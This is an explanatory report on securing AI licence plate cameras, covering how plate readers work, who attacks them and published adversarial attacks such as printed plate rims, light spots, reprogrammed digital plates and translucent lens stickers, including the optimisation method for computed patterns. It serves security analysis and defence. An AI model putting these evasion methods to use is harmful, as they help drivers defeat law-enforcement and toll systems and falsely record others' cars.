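# Securing AI licence plate cameras against adversarial inputs, tampering and model theft

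## How a plate-reading camera works and where it can be attacked

Automatic licence plate recognition (ALPR, or automatic number plate recognition, ANPR, in Britain) finds a vehicle's plate in an image and turns it into text. Police forces use it to look for stolen cars and wanted people, toll operators to bill drivers, and car parks to raise barriers. Each read goes into a database with a time and place, so a network of cameras also builds up a history of where vehicles have been, including the many that are of no interest to anybody. SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number* reports that 293 readers in Oakland, California, made more than 638 million reads in 2025, about 6,000 per reader per day, and that very few of them flagged a crime.

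Many of these devices are edge cameras, which run some or all of their neural networks on their own processor instead of on a server. An edge camera is mounted on a pole or vehicle, usually unguarded, and has to accept whatever light enters the lens. An attacker can therefore put something in front of the camera that makes its models err, or attack the device's case, storage or network connection.

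Much of the recent evidence concerns one American company, Flock Safety. Jalopnik's *Hackers Figured Out How Flock Camera Systems Actually Work* puts its network at over 100,000 cameras, while The New Republic's *Hacked Data Shows What Flock Cameras Really Record* gives a more cautious figure of tens of thousands. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media and the magazine WIRED published a joint analysis of data from a Flock camera that hackers had taken down from above a road. The analysis examines a commercial device in unusual detail, but it covers only one unit.

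### One car, from trigger to alert

Some plate-reading cameras film continuously and search every frame for a plate, while others wait for a trigger. A teardown on the website CEHRP (2022) showed that a motion sensor triggered an older Flock unit, so it would probably photograph people and bicycles as well as cars.

At 100 km/h a car moves 28 millimetres in a thousandth of a second, and the character strokes on a British plate are 14 millimetres wide. Most of that movement is towards the lens rather than across the picture, which reduces the blur, but the camera still needs a fast shutter, and that makes the picture dark. Plates are retroreflective, meaning they send light back towards its source, so an infrared lamp beside the lens makes the plate bright in an otherwise nearly black frame without dazzling the driver. That frame doesn't show the car's colour, so many cameras also take a visible-light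 exposure. According to the joint analysis, which Townhall quotes at length, the Flock camera's code used different exposures for the plate and the wider scene. A typical passing vehicle produced about 28 images, and some produced more than 100.

The plate detector, a neural network, then finds each plate and outputs the coordinates of a rectangle around it (the detection box) and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A high threshold loses dirty and distant plates, while a low one lets in more objects that aren't plates. Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) reports that the Flock detector sometimes cropped bumper stickers and dealership frames, and in one video an American flag patch on a motorcyclist's saddlebag. The score measures how strongly the network's output favours an answer, not the probability that the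 answer is right. An adversarial pattern, one computed to make a model err, can produce a wrong answer with a high score.

Researchers score a box by its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the true plate divided by the total area the two cover together. A perfect box scores 1. If the plate measures 100 by 50 pixels and the box around it 120 by 60, the score is 5,000/7,200, or 0.69. The software then passes on only the part of the image inside the box, so a box that is too tight cuts off characters, and one that is too loose includes the plate's surroundings, where a driver may have put something.

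The crop goes to the plate reader model, which does the OCR (optical character recognition). The open-source package fast-alpr is a convenient example because anyone can inspect both of its stages. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) describes an attack on fast-alpr and the package's two parts. The detector, from the YOLO family, finds objects in a single pass over an image of 384 by 384 pixels, and the reader is a small transformer network. The reader outputs a grid of probabilities, with one row for each character position and one column for each possible symbol, and the software takes the most likely symbol in each row. Small uncertainties at each position add up quickly. If the top probability is 0.99 in each of seven positions, the probability that the whole plate is right is 0.93, assuming that the model's probabilities are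 accurate and errors are independent. At 0.95 per position, it is 0.70.

The usual measure of error in a plate read is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Reading ABC1234 as A8C1234 is a distance of 1, and so is dropping the final 4. Kalidasu and Ganapathy compute the distance from both the true plate and a plate the attacker has chosen, which correspond to two attack goals. Disruption means preventing a correct read, so a distance of 1 from the true plate is enough. Impersonation means making the camera read the attacker's chosen plate, which requires a distance of 0 from that plate. Impersonation is much harder, and it can falsely record somebody else's car at the scene.

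Software then strips spaces from the string and may change a letter O to a zero where the local plate format requires a digit. It may also add the region or country, which some models for fast-alpr's default reader can predict, according to fast-plate-ocr's documentation, *Fast & Lightweight License Plate OCR*. These steps correct accidental misreadings, but they don't stop an attack that makes the system read a different, correctly formatted plate number.

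In the last step, the system checks each plate it reads against a hot list of wanted plates and sends an alert if it finds a match. A paper by the ACLU, the American civil liberties organisation, quotes Flock as saying that the nearest officer typically gets the alert within a few seconds. An operator can require an exact match or tolerate a small error, but tolerating errors can cause false alerts. With 36 possible symbols, a seven-character plate has 7 × 35 = 245 variants that differ by one character. Tolerating one wrong character means that any of these variants on a real car would also trigger the alert. People can introduce the same error when they type in a plate. *Hackers find encryption keys stored on stolen Flock camera despite company's denials*, from Tom's Hardware, mentions a car reviewer whom police needlessly "ambushed" over a mistyped plate.

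### What runs on the camera, and what a thief gets

Every ALPR system has to carry out roughly these steps, but designs divide them differently between the pole and the server room. With fast-alpr, all of them can run locally, without a server. FastALPR's documentation describes a default detector and a default reader, and users can replace either with another model. Both defaults run on ONNX Runtime, a common engine for running neural networks.

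The Flock camera appears to have done only part of the processing itself. Tom's Hardware reports that its software detected people, vehicles, bicycles and plate-like shapes, cropped them and sent the crops on with the original images. Reading the plate and working out the make, model and colour seem to happen on Flock's servers. Cox (2026), in *Hackers Stole Flock's Camera Software*, writes that the servers "presumably" do the reading, and the analysts could not look everywhere because much of the camera's most sensitive storage remained encrypted. Hailo, which makes AI chips, describes one alternative design that reads plates on the camera itself and another that uses a rugged processing box by the road to serve one or more cameras.

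What a thief gets from a stolen camera depends on how much of the processing the camera does. If it reads plates itself, the thief gets both models and any recent reads still stored on it as searchable text. If it also matches plates against a hot list, the thief gets that list too. Stealing fast-alpr's default models gains nothing, since anyone can download them. But a company that has trained a reader on its own images loses that work to the thief.

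A camera that leaves plate reading to servers stores less, but the stolen Flock unit still held video clips, an encryption key and detection models. TechSpot's *Hackers stole a Flock camera and found 27,321 video clips* (2026) reports that each clip was a second or two long and that the key was on an unencrypted part of the storage. According to Digital Trends' *Hackers tore down a Flock camera*, WIRED ran the models on its own footage, and they detected a person in a selfie. The analysis, as far as it went, found no plate-reading software.

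An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and black-box if not. An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each change to the image would alter the output. An attacker without them can query the system and observe its answers, if it returns any, or compute a pattern on another model and hope that it also works on the real one. A pattern that works on a model other than the one it was computed on is said to transfer. Stealing a Flock-type camera would therefore make an attack on the detector white-box, but an attack on the reader would remain black-box if the reader runs on a server.

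Running the plate reader on a server has its own risks. The camera must store a credential to reach the server, and a poorly designed credential gives access to more than one device. Hackaday's *Surveillance Camera Security?* (2026) describes a hard-coded key in the stolen unit that would give access to information from any Flock camera. The server also gathers images in one place that many users can search. Cox cites a WIRED finding that more than 2,000 agencies could reach the records of the cameras in Alpharetta, Georgia. On security grounds alone, neither arrangement is clearly better, because reading plates on the camera puts more valuable material inside each device, while reading them on a server makes security depend more on the camera's credentials and the central store.

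### The latency budget

A moving car does not wait for the software. The latency budget is the time that the device has to process a frame before the next one, or the next vehicle, arrives. At 100 km/h the car covers 27.8 metres a second. Suppose that its plate is readable over 15 metres of road, because farther off it fills too few pixels and nearer it slides out of the picture. Then:

- time in the readable zone: 15 m ÷ 27.8 m/s = 0.54 s
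- frames at 30 per second: 0.54 × 30 ≈ 16
- time per frame: 1,000 ms ÷ 30 ≈ 33 ms

The camera gets about 32 frames of a car travelling at 50 km/h and about 12 at 130 km/h. To keep up, the software must process each frame in 33 milliseconds on average, though the alert can follow seconds later. If frames take 50 milliseconds on average, they queue up until memory runs out or the software drops some. The system can tolerate some dropped frames, since even at 100 milliseconds per frame it still processes five frames of the car. But each lost frame reduces the chance of a clean read and, if the software compares reads across frames, leaves it with fewer to compare.

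The table shows roughly how much of the budget the models use. It relies on Doubango's *Automatic Number/License Plate Recognition (ANPR / ALPR)*, which gives speeds for detection and reading together on several small computers. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, so the table shows only orders of magnitude. The last two columns come from division and subtraction.

| Computer | Frames per second | Time per frame | Left over from 33 ms |
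|---|---|---|---|
| Raspberry Pi 5 | 37 | 27 ms | 6 ms |
| Orange Pi 5 | 310 | 3.2 ms | 30 ms |
| Qualcomm QCS6490 | 317 | 3.2 ms | 30 ms |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin board | 472 | 2.1 ms | 31 ms |

A defence that ran both models ten times on each frame would take about 32 milliseconds on the Qualcomm chip, just within the time available. On the Raspberry Pi it would take 270 milliseconds, which leaves time for two frames per car. Real cameras have less spare processing time than the table suggests, because the same chip may also have to compress images, encrypt them and run the modem's software. Traffic also adds work, since the camera has to read four crops when four plates are in view.

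A camera that takes a burst of stills and processes them afterwards has more time, because it only has to finish before the next vehicle arrives. The Flock unit logged around 3,300 vehicles on a typical day, an average of one every 26 seconds. Traffic is uneven, though. If cars pass two seconds apart at rush hour, a camera taking 28 images per car has 71 milliseconds to process each image before a backlog starts.

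The logs covered about 21 days, some 50,200 vehicles and 1.6 million images, or 32 images per vehicle. Some of those days were probably incomplete, because a health check that ran every two minutes left more than 12,000 entries, according to Blaze Media, which is equivalent to about 17 full days. The camera had a processor comparable to a midrange smartphone's and ran around 20 built-in apps for jobs such as motion detection, photography and uploading. The logs recorded crashes, reboots and some 27,000 errors from attempts to save full-resolution images to storage that was already full. These failures occurred without any reported attack, which suggests that the camera has little spare capacity for an attacker to exhaust.

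The cameras also have limited power and bandwidth. *How Do Flock Cameras Work?* (Krome, 2026) describes solar-powered units that record traffic day and night, and the older unit that CEHRP opened held a large lithium-ion battery and a cellular modem. A processor that draws five watts around the clock uses 120 watt-hours a day, not counting the lamp and modem, and a small panel may not supply that much on a dark winter day. The motion trigger saves power by letting the parts that use the most power sleep. Uploading every image is also impractical. The 1.6 million images come to about 76,000 a day, which at an illustrative one megabyte each would be 76 gigabytes a day over a mobile connection. The text of 3,300 reads, at half a kilobyte each, is under two megabytes. Cropping and selecting images on the camera is a compromise between uploading everything and uploading only text.

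### Who attacks, and with what access

The driver never touches the camera. He controls only his vehicle, his plate and what surrounds the plate, so his attack must work through the lens. Where the plate-reading software runs affects what he can learn and test beforehand, but not the light he can send to the camera. He does not need to be an expert. Kalidasu and Ganapathy limited themselves to a budget of 100 dollars and left all the programming to commercial AI coding tools, though they assumed the attacker already had the model's weights.

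A passer-by can reach the lens, the pole and the solar panel. Passers-by have been the most visible attackers in American towns. Townhall cites a Guardian count of at least 33 cases, across 23 states, in which people damaged or destroyed Flock cameras in explicit protest against surveillance. Painting the lens is a crude attack, but it disrupts every read until somebody cleans the paint off.

Someone who steals a camera can examine it on a workbench for as long as they like, and so can someone who buys one legally second-hand. Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* reports that the security researcher Jon Gaines examined a Flock camera he had bought online. Flock accepts his findings as legitimate but says that the situation with cameras in use is less straightforward, and that its system has never suffered a real breach. This objection has some force for settings that differ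 between discarded and working cameras, but less for the hardware design, which may well be the same in both. It is also weaker against the hackers of 2026, who took their camera from the roadside.

Network intruders need no physical access to a camera. They may find one whose feed is open to anyone. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet* describes live feeds on which reporters watched a man rollerblade through Brookhaven, Georgia. Intruders may also log in using someone else's account. According to Jalopnik, 3 per cent of Flock's police customers had declined multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password), and the company made it compulsory only in August 2026.

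Insiders can misuse the system without breaking in, because they have a valid login. SlashGear reports that the police chief of Sedgwick, Kansas, searched for his former girlfriend's plate 164 times in four months. Suppliers also count as insiders, because the operator has already installed their hardware and software. The older Flock unit contained a modem from one firm and a computing module from another, and anyone who installs a ready-made model trusts whoever published the file.

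These people have six goals. Disruption and impersonation concern the read itself. Delay means slowing the device until it misses vehicles or sends alerts too late. Data theft covers images, reads, hot lists and keys. Model theft, or model extraction, means obtaining a model's weights, or a working imitation, without permission. False records are database entries for events that never happened, or changes to true entries. Impersonation creates false records through what the camera sees, but somebody with the right access can write them directly.

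| Attacker | Access | Knowledge of the models | Goals within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Own vehicle and plate, through the lens only | Black-box; white-box if the weights are public or leaked | Disruption, impersonation, delay |
| Passer-by | Lens, housing, pole, power supply, the view in front of the camera | Usually none, and needs none | Disruption, delay; false records from objects placed in view |
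| Thief or second-hand buyer | The whole device: storage, chips, debugging connections | White-box for every model that the device holds and the buyer can decrypt | Data theft, model theft; false records if its credentials still work |
| Network intruder | Exposed feeds, device software, accounts, server interfaces | Black-box through queries; white-box after breaking into the device | Data theft, model theft, false records, disruption, delay |
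| Insider or supplier | Valid accounts, updates, components, training data | Often white-box | All six |

The choice of technique also depends on the attacker's access. Kalidasu and Ganapathy sort six earlier attacks on plate readers by what they require, and three work only if the attacker can alter the image after the camera has captured it. A driver can't do that, and needs a physical object that works at different distances, at different angles and in different light. This is usually an adversarial patch, a pattern designed to mislead the model that covers only a limited area. Someone who has broken into the device could alter the image, but it would be simpler to alter the text read from the plate.

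The attacks in the table can be combined. If one person steals a camera and publishes its models, a stranger hundreds of miles away can use them to compute a pattern designed to fool them, with no more access to the camera than any other motorist. If the thief also finds the code for a defence, the stranger can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed using knowledge of that defence. A camera's resistance to altered plates therefore depends partly on how well its case and storage resist a thief, and a test that gives the attacker no knowledge of the model is a valid measure of security only until someone opens a unit.

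## Plates and vehicles altered to be misread

The simplest way for a driver to mislead a plate reader is to use another vehicle's number. The camera reads the plate correctly but records the wrong vehicle. Researchers have paid more attention to a subtler method, in which the number stays correct and legible to people but a computed pattern on or around the plate makes the software misread it. Such patterns can work very well in tests, but most tests have used edited photographs or a single parked car, so the results are weaker evidence about traffic passing a roadside camera.

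### Why a computed pattern misleads a network

A neural network turns an image into scores by multiplying pixel values by weights, adding up the results and repeating this over many layers. Goodfellow and colleagues, cited by Kalidasu and Ganapathy, showed that when the pixels change only a little, the scores change almost in proportion. Many tiny pixel changes can therefore change a score substantially if they all move it in the same direction.

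The fast-alpr detector takes in 384 by 384 pixels in three colours, or 442,368 numbers. If a score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with every weight either 0.001 or −0.001, changing each number by 0.01 in a random direction would typically move the score by about 0.007, because the changes would mostly cancel out. Choosing each direction to raise the score would move it by 4.4, about 665 times as far.

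The arithmetic helps to explain why random marks rarely fool a plate reader, although a real network isn't a plain sum. In *RoLMA*, a 2019 attack that shines spots of light on a plate, Zha, Meng and colleagues tried both random and computed spots on 2,000 plate images. The open-source reader HyperLPR returned a wrong number for 1.9 per cent of the images with random spots and 97.3 per cent with computed spots.

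A patch covers only a small part of the camera's picture, so it has to change the pixels there much more. Parts of the network's inner layers then respond so strongly to the pattern that they drown out the response to the plate itself. The pattern also has to keep working as the car moves. An attacker who has the model's weights therefore starts from a collection of photographs and searches for the pattern P that makes this quantity as small as possible:

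E[ L( f( A(x, P, t) ), y ) ] + λR(P)

- x is a photograph of the vehicle, and t is a random change of distance, angle or light.
- A(x, P, t) is the same photograph with the pattern inserted and the change applied.
- f is the model under attack, and y is the output that the attacker wants from it.
- L, the loss, measures how far the model's output is from y. For impersonation, y is the chosen plate number. For disruption any wrong answer will do, so the attacker can reward distance from the true number instead.
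- E is the average over all the photographs and all the random changes.
- R(P) is a penalty on patterns that a printer would reproduce badly or that depend on single pixels, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

A pattern optimised for one photograph may fail once the car is two metres farther away. Attackers can instead optimise the pattern's average performance over many distances, which favours a pattern that works fairly well at all of them. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. It accounts only for changes the attacker thought to include, and a camera may add others.

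The choice of f determines what the attacker can achieve. An attack on the plate detector tries to push the confidence score below the threshold so that the software never crops the plate. The result is disruption, because the software outputs no text. An attack on the plate reader changes the probabilities of individual characters, so it can also produce an impersonation. But a pattern beside the plate affects the reader only if the detection box is loose enough to include it.

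A wrong number also has to look like a real one because, as Zha and colleagues point out, the operator may send the picture of a badly formatted read to a human, who would read the plate correctly. In *On the feasibility of attacking Thai LPR systems with adversarial examples*, Jiamsuchon, Suaboot and Rattanavipanon (2023) chose a goal between disruption and impersonation. They accepted any wrong number that was valid, and simplified validity to two Thai consonants followed by four digits.

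### A printed rim around one plate

The best-documented test on a real car is of the Street-legal Physical Adversarial Rim (SPAR), a printed poster that sits behind the licence plate and shows as a patterned border around it. Kalidasu and Ganapathy published this white-box attack in April 2026. They used 240 photographs of the car to compute a pattern for that car, its plate and one program, fast-alpr. A print studio charged about 50 dollars for the posters.

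SPAR attacks both the plate detector and the reader. Its loss rewards low detector confidence and a detection box that stretches to cover the rim, since including the rim in the crop can interfere with the reader. The designers made one version for disruption and another for impersonation. They photographed the parked car with a phone from a grid of 90 positions, up to 15 metres behind it and 6 metres to either side, in four kinds of light. In full sun they also used a drone at heights of up to 3.5 metres.

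| Test | Change in correct reads, disruption rim | Chosen number returned, impersonation rim |
|---|---|---|
| Rim inserted digitally | −72.5% | 15.9% |
| Printed rim, all photographs | −49.2% | 13.8% |
| Printed rim, best light | −60.0% (full sun) | 17.8% (dusk) |
| Printed rim, night with flash | +35% | Mostly failed |

The middle column compares the same car with and without the rim. If fast-alpr reads 80 out of 100 photographs correctly without the rim, a fall of 49.2 per cent leaves about 41. The impersonation figures are based on only 90 positions, so 17.8 per cent is about 16 photographs. Even if the 90 were independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 11 and 27 per cent.

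The disruption rim seems to have affected the reader more than the detector. In the digital test, it reduced the detector's average confidence to 0.766, which would still be above many thresholds. When the detector found the plate, the reader misread it 46.6 per cent of the time. Distance affected the results more than angle did, but this was also true of the bare plate.

Kalidasu and Ganapathy then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When they stopped drawing the rim in correct perspective during the computation, correct reads in the digital test roughly doubled and successful impersonations fell by 70.4 per cent. Removing the penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels also nearly doubled correct reads and almost eliminated successful impersonations. The finished rims contained large shapes resembling letters and digits. The researchers think fine speckles fit the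 training pictures but fail on new ones, while large shapes exploit the features the plate reader uses to recognise characters. This is plausible, but they did not examine the network's inner layers to check it.

At night with a flash, the disruption rim backfired. Correct reads rose by 35 per cent and missed plates fell by 44.3 per cent. The retroreflective plate returned much of the flash to the camera, while the matt paper around it scattered the light and stayed dark. A dark border contains little that the software could misread as a character. Kalidasu and Ganapathy believe that the rim even helped the detector find the plate, which was the hard part in these pictures, because they had designed the rim to make the detector draw a box around it. Once fast-alpr had found the plate, the strong contrast made the characters easy to read. The researchers suspect that a rim made of a different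 material would work, but they didn't test one.

The "street-legal" in SPAR's name rests on the researchers' own untested legal argument. Texas law forbids coverings on a plate, attached stickers and emblems, and illuminated devices that make the plate harder to read. SPAR sits behind the plate and hides none of it. The researchers cite a ruling that a plate frame does not count as an "insignia" under the statute, and two others under which a frame can be illegal if it covers part of the legible text. These rulings concern what a frame is and what it covers, so a court might take a different view of a border whose only purpose is to defeat a camera. Other states also have different rules.

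### Light spots, dirt marks and digital plates

Zha and colleagues ran the fullest physical test before SPAR. They fitted small lamps near the plate of a parked car and adjusted them, for about three minutes on average, until the picture resembled the one they had computed. They then filmed the plate from two or three metres away, at several angles. HyperLPR misread 843 of the 922 usable frames (91.4 per cent) with an average confidence of 87 per cent, so a confidence threshold would have stopped few of these errors.

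That success rate is much higher than SPAR's, but the test was much easier. The researchers had discarded 678 of their 1,600 frames as blurred, the camera stayed within three metres of the plate, and the remaining frames came from two one-minute videos of a single car. The wrong number differed from the right one in only one character. In digital tests that counted any wrong number as a success, computed spots worked on 99.7 per cent of real photographs, many of them blurred, and 94.9 per cent of clean synthetic plates. A sharper camera may therefore give some protection, but a difference of five points is not much to rely on.

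One clear advantage of the lamps was that people could still read the plate. In a survey with 101 valid responses, participants read 93.6 per cent of the altered plates correctly. Most of those who noticed the spots took them for ordinary light, such as the plate lamp. Zha and colleagues thought a plate people can still read would probably not break the law, but Kalidasu and Ganapathy note that Texas explicitly bans illuminated devices that interfere with reading a plate.

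An altered plate can also be made to look muddy. Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Spot Evasion Attacks*, proposed adding computed spots to images of plates, and Kalidasu and Ganapathy report that the method had a success rate of 93.3 per cent without access to the model's weights. The test was digital, so it did not show whether a driver could put the spots in the right places and keep them there through rain. An attacker can also change only the lightness of the plate's background, which is less conspicuous because the colours and characters stay the same. This requires a print that reproduces small differences in grey accurately and a camera that preserves them.

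Digital plates avoid the printing problem because they replace the metal sheet with an electronic-paper display. *CIAplates* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2026) used commercially available digital plates to display computed patterns. It reports successful attacks on two dedicated plate-reading products, OpenALPR and Plate Recognizer, and on Qwen3-VL, a general model that answers questions about images. The tests took place on a test bed and in real-world conditions. The patterns changed less than 6.2 per cent of the plate's area, or about 4.5 square inches on a standard American plate of 12 by 6 inches.

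This is important evidence because it covers three very different systems, while SPAR covers one. But the abstract gives no success rates, and an attack that works once in twenty passes would matter far less than one that works every time. The researchers say defenders can put countermeasures into practice, but the abstract does not describe them. A display is a particular problem for anyone inspecting cars, because a driver who controls it could show the pattern only when he wants and an ordinary plate the rest of the time.

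An attacker must first gain control of the digital plate. Popular Science's *Researchers hack digital license plates, demonstrating way to evade tolls and cops* describes how the security firm IOActive did this to a popular brand of plate by fault injection, which means disturbing a chip so that it skips a check or changes a value. An attacker could then replace the plate number with any text. The brand was Reviver, and according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Digital License Plates* (2024), the weakness is in the chips, so a software update can't fix it and the company would have to replace the chips in every display.

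That attack requires physical access to the plate, which a dishonest owner has. An earlier flaw in Reviver's online service was worse for honest owners because attackers could exploit it remotely. The Drive's *Hackers Exploited California's Fancy Digital License Plates to Locate Cars* reports that researchers could see where customers' vehicles were and change the text on their plates. Reviver said it fixed the flaw within 24 hours.

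Anyone who can rewrite a digital plate's display has little need for a pattern computed to fool cameras, since they can show another car's number, which every camera will read correctly. The pattern is more useful when a police officer might check the plate, because the number the officer sees will match the car and its owner while the camera records something else.

### From test photographs to passing cars

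The digital tests are a poor guide to what happens on a road. In SPAR, correct reads fell by 72.5 per cent with a digital rim and by 49.2 per cent with a printed one. The comparison isn't exact, because the printed figure also includes the drone pictures. But a smaller fall with the printed rim makes sense, because an image editor can add a fully bright rim to a night-time picture, while a printed one stays dark. In full sun, the fall with the printed rim was 60 per cent, closer to the digital result.

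Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, in *REAP*, measured this problem on a larger scale, using road signs instead of plates. They labelled 14,651 signs in street photographs and wrote software that draws a patch on each sign with matching perspective and lighting. They then compared the results with a simpler test of the kind common in earlier work, which pastes a synthetic sign onto a random background. With a patch 10 inches square, the success rate against three detectors was:

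| Detector | Simple test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |

Lighting mattered more than perspective. When the researchers left out the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. The signs that were easiest to attack in the simple test were often not the easiest in the realistic one, so readers can't correct the figures in older papers simply by halving them.

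This is a strong reason to distrust success rates above 90 per cent from edited images, but it doesn't give a rate for plates. Hingun and colleagues used one patch for all signs of a type, whereas SPAR's designers fitted their rim to a single plate, an easier task. When Hingun and colleagues fitted patches to individual signs, success against one detector they had trained to resist patches rose from 5.1 to 16.0 per cent. Their realistic test is also a simulation.

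The camera's own software also changes the pattern when it removes noise and adjusts colour and contrast. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, Wei, Wang and colleagues used two cameras and four phones to photograph people carrying the same patches, taking 20 pictures of each patch with each device. One well-known older patch hid the person from the detector in 35 per cent of the pictures from one camera and in none from one of the phones. Kalidasu and Ganapathy's photographs came from a phone and a drone, so a plate camera with different processing might give quite different results.

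Attackers can work around that difference, though. Wei and colleagues added a simulation of the camera's processing to their calculation, and the resulting patch succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of the pictures on all six devices. An attacker can include any source of variation he knows about in the average, just as he includes distance and angle.

A larger gap in the evidence is that Kalidasu and Ganapathy did not test infrared cameras, as they acknowledge. Some inks that look very different to the eye look almost the same under a plate camera's infrared lamp, so a colourful pattern might turn into a plain grey border. The closest substitute for an infrared test is their flash photographs, and an infrared lamp beside the lens would presumably make a plate stand out from a paper rim in much the same way. SPAR as built would therefore probably do little at night against an infrared camera,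 but only a test could confirm this.

The published rates are also per picture, while a camera takes several pictures of a passing car. Errors in those frames aren't independent, since the same pattern is in every frame. Suppose a camera normally reads 90 per cent of frames correctly and SPAR reduces this by 49.2 per cent, to 46 per cent. If errors were independent, the chance of misreading all 16 frames of a car at 100 km/h would be about 1 in 18,000. But in the six pictures of the altered plate that Zha and colleagues list, taken from different distances and angles, HyperLPR returns the same wrong number each time. Comparing those reads would only increase confidence in the wrong number. Neither SPAR nor RoLMA provides the useful measurement, which is the share of whole passes by moving cars that end in a wrong or missing record.

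It is also uncertain how well patterns transfer to commercial systems. In *Adversarial Attacks on License Plate Recognition Systems*, Gu, Su and colleagues (2020) altered digital images to fool HyperLPR and showed some that also fooled the plate reader of the Chinese company Baidu. These selected examples show that transfer happens, but not how often. Kalidasu and Ganapathy tried their disruption rim on a larger version of the same detector, where it reduced confidence by 14.2 per cent on average, compared with 20.5 per cent on the smaller one. The two versions share a design, so this is a weak test of transfer. The researchers did not test commercial systems, to avoid causing harm, and do not claim that SPAR would work on any other plate, vehicle or program.

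Research on traffic signs gives another reason for caution. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that patterns computed pixel by pixel are often conspicuous and tend to overfit, so they work well on what the attacker fitted them to and worse elsewhere. CIAplates is the best evidence on the other side, because Plate Recognizer is a commercial product. Testers have to try the particular camera they want to assess, because neither success nor failure on fast-alpr shows whether that camera is vulnerable.

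A popular video from 2026 shows how little an informal trial can establish. The YouTube channel Donut Media wrapped the body of a Toyota Yaris in a computed pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. The team wanted to stop the camera from detecting a vehicle at all, so the trial did not test plate reading. Carscoops reports that the camera detected the bare car with over 90 per cent confidence and still detected the wrapped car. The camera failed to trigger only after the team had covered the windows too.

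The camera may have missed the car because of the pattern, or because a car without visible windows looks less like a car. Testing a second Yaris with a plain wrap and covered windows, or repeating the passes in different light, would have separated the two explanations. The pattern's maker took part in the trial and supplied the confidence threshold used to define success. The video shows that one camera can miss one very unusual car, but it doesn't measure how well the pattern works. Driving with covered side windows would also be dangerous because the driver can't see out of them.

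### Computed patterns compared with cloned and covered plates

A driver who clones a plate copies another vehicle's number, which requires no model, photographs or knowledge of the camera. Plate readers read the copied number as well as they would the original, so more accurate recognition software reads cloned plates more reliably and does not stop cloning. To detect a clone, the operator has to notice that the car is the wrong make or colour, or that the same number has appeared in two distant places within a few minutes.

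SPAR compares badly with this. Its impersonation rim produced the chosen number in 13.8 per cent of photographs, and that number differed from the real one in only two characters. A seven-character plate has 21 × 35 × 35 = 25,725 variants that differ in exactly two places, out of more than 78 billion possible strings. A driver who wants to frame a particular person or use a particular resident's parking permit will rarely own a plate close enough to the target. Nobody has shown that a rim can produce a very different number.

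Covering the plate is cruder still and only disrupts the read. A cover, a coating or a thick layer of dirt reduces the light that returns to the camera, which lowers the picture's contrast whichever model is used. However, an officer can see many of these things, and the law already deals with them. Texas bans coverings in general terms, whereas Kalidasu and Ganapathy relied on a statute and three court rulings to argue that their rim is allowed.

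Computed patterns have the advantage that an officer can still read the true number and the driver has an innocent explanation. Kalidasu and Ganapathy expect spot attacks to be the hardest to police because nobody can easily tell whether a driver put mud on the plate deliberately or picked it up on a dirt track. Patterns may also become easier to produce. SPAR's designers needed only a few hours to label their photographs, and somebody who already had the weights and working software could repeat the process for other cars.

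For now, cloned and covered plates are almost certainly the larger threat. Drivers can use them without knowing anything about the camera's software, and they don't depend on an attack transferring from one model to another. The published computed patterns are demonstrations by researchers and video makers, and the one with the most thorough physical test made matters worse for the attacker under a flash. An operator with a limited budget would do better to check reads against the vehicle's make and colour before hardening the reader against patches. That order could change if someone published the weights of a widely used commercial reader, or if full results from digital plates showed high success rates on moving cars.

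Counting incidents won't easily settle the comparison. The owner of a cloned number may learn of the clone only when somebody else's fine arrives, so complaints miss clones that have not yet caused trouble. A computed pattern that disrupts a read leaves the same blank or garbled entry as a dirty plate. To tell them apart, the operator has to keep the pictures from failed reads and have a person check a sample. This isn't possible if the detector missed the plate and the camera kept no picture.

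## Interference with the lens, the sensor and the camera's view

Interference with the camera can affect the record of every car that passes, whereas an altered plate affects only one. The crude methods need little equipment beyond a ladder. Most of the subtler ones come from research on self-driving cars, so their success rates are for cameras that detect traffic signs and obstacles. A plate camera stays in one place, lights the scene with its own infrared lamp and reads small characters. These differences make some attacks easier and others harder.

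### Covering, blurring and turning the camera

Paint or tape over the lens blocks the light and leaves a dark or uniform picture. A loss of focus is harder to notice because somebody glancing at the video would still see cars and lanes. If a British plate 520 millimetres wide spans 100 pixels, each character stroke is less than three pixels wide, so a blur of a few pixels is enough to merge the strokes with the gaps between them.

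Plate cameras usually have a narrow field of view, so a small turn can move the road out of view. At a distance of 20 metres, turning the camera by 10 degrees moves the centre of its view 3.5 metres sideways, roughly the width of a lane. The camera may then keep reading plates correctly, but from the wrong lane. Wind, dust and spiders can cause the same faults, so an operator needs to detect them whether or not anyone is attacking.

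### A translucent sticker on the lens

A translucent sticker alters the picture without blocking it. It sits too close to the lens to be in focus, so each coloured spot becomes a soft tint over a large area. Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, calculate each pixel as

new value = (1 − α) × original value + α × sticker colour

where α is the sticker's opacity at that point. With α at 0.4, a pixel of brightness 200 under a spot of brightness 50 becomes 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 50 = 140. The researchers computed eight blurred ovals that would hide stop signs from the detector YOLOv5 but leave other objects visible. They printed the ovals on transparent paper, stuck them to a webcam and filmed driving videos on a computer screen.

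| Sticker | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Computed ovals | 42.3% | 21.5% |
| Random ovals | 20.6% | 19.3% |
| Plain red film | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Plain cyan film | 98.9% | 81.6% |

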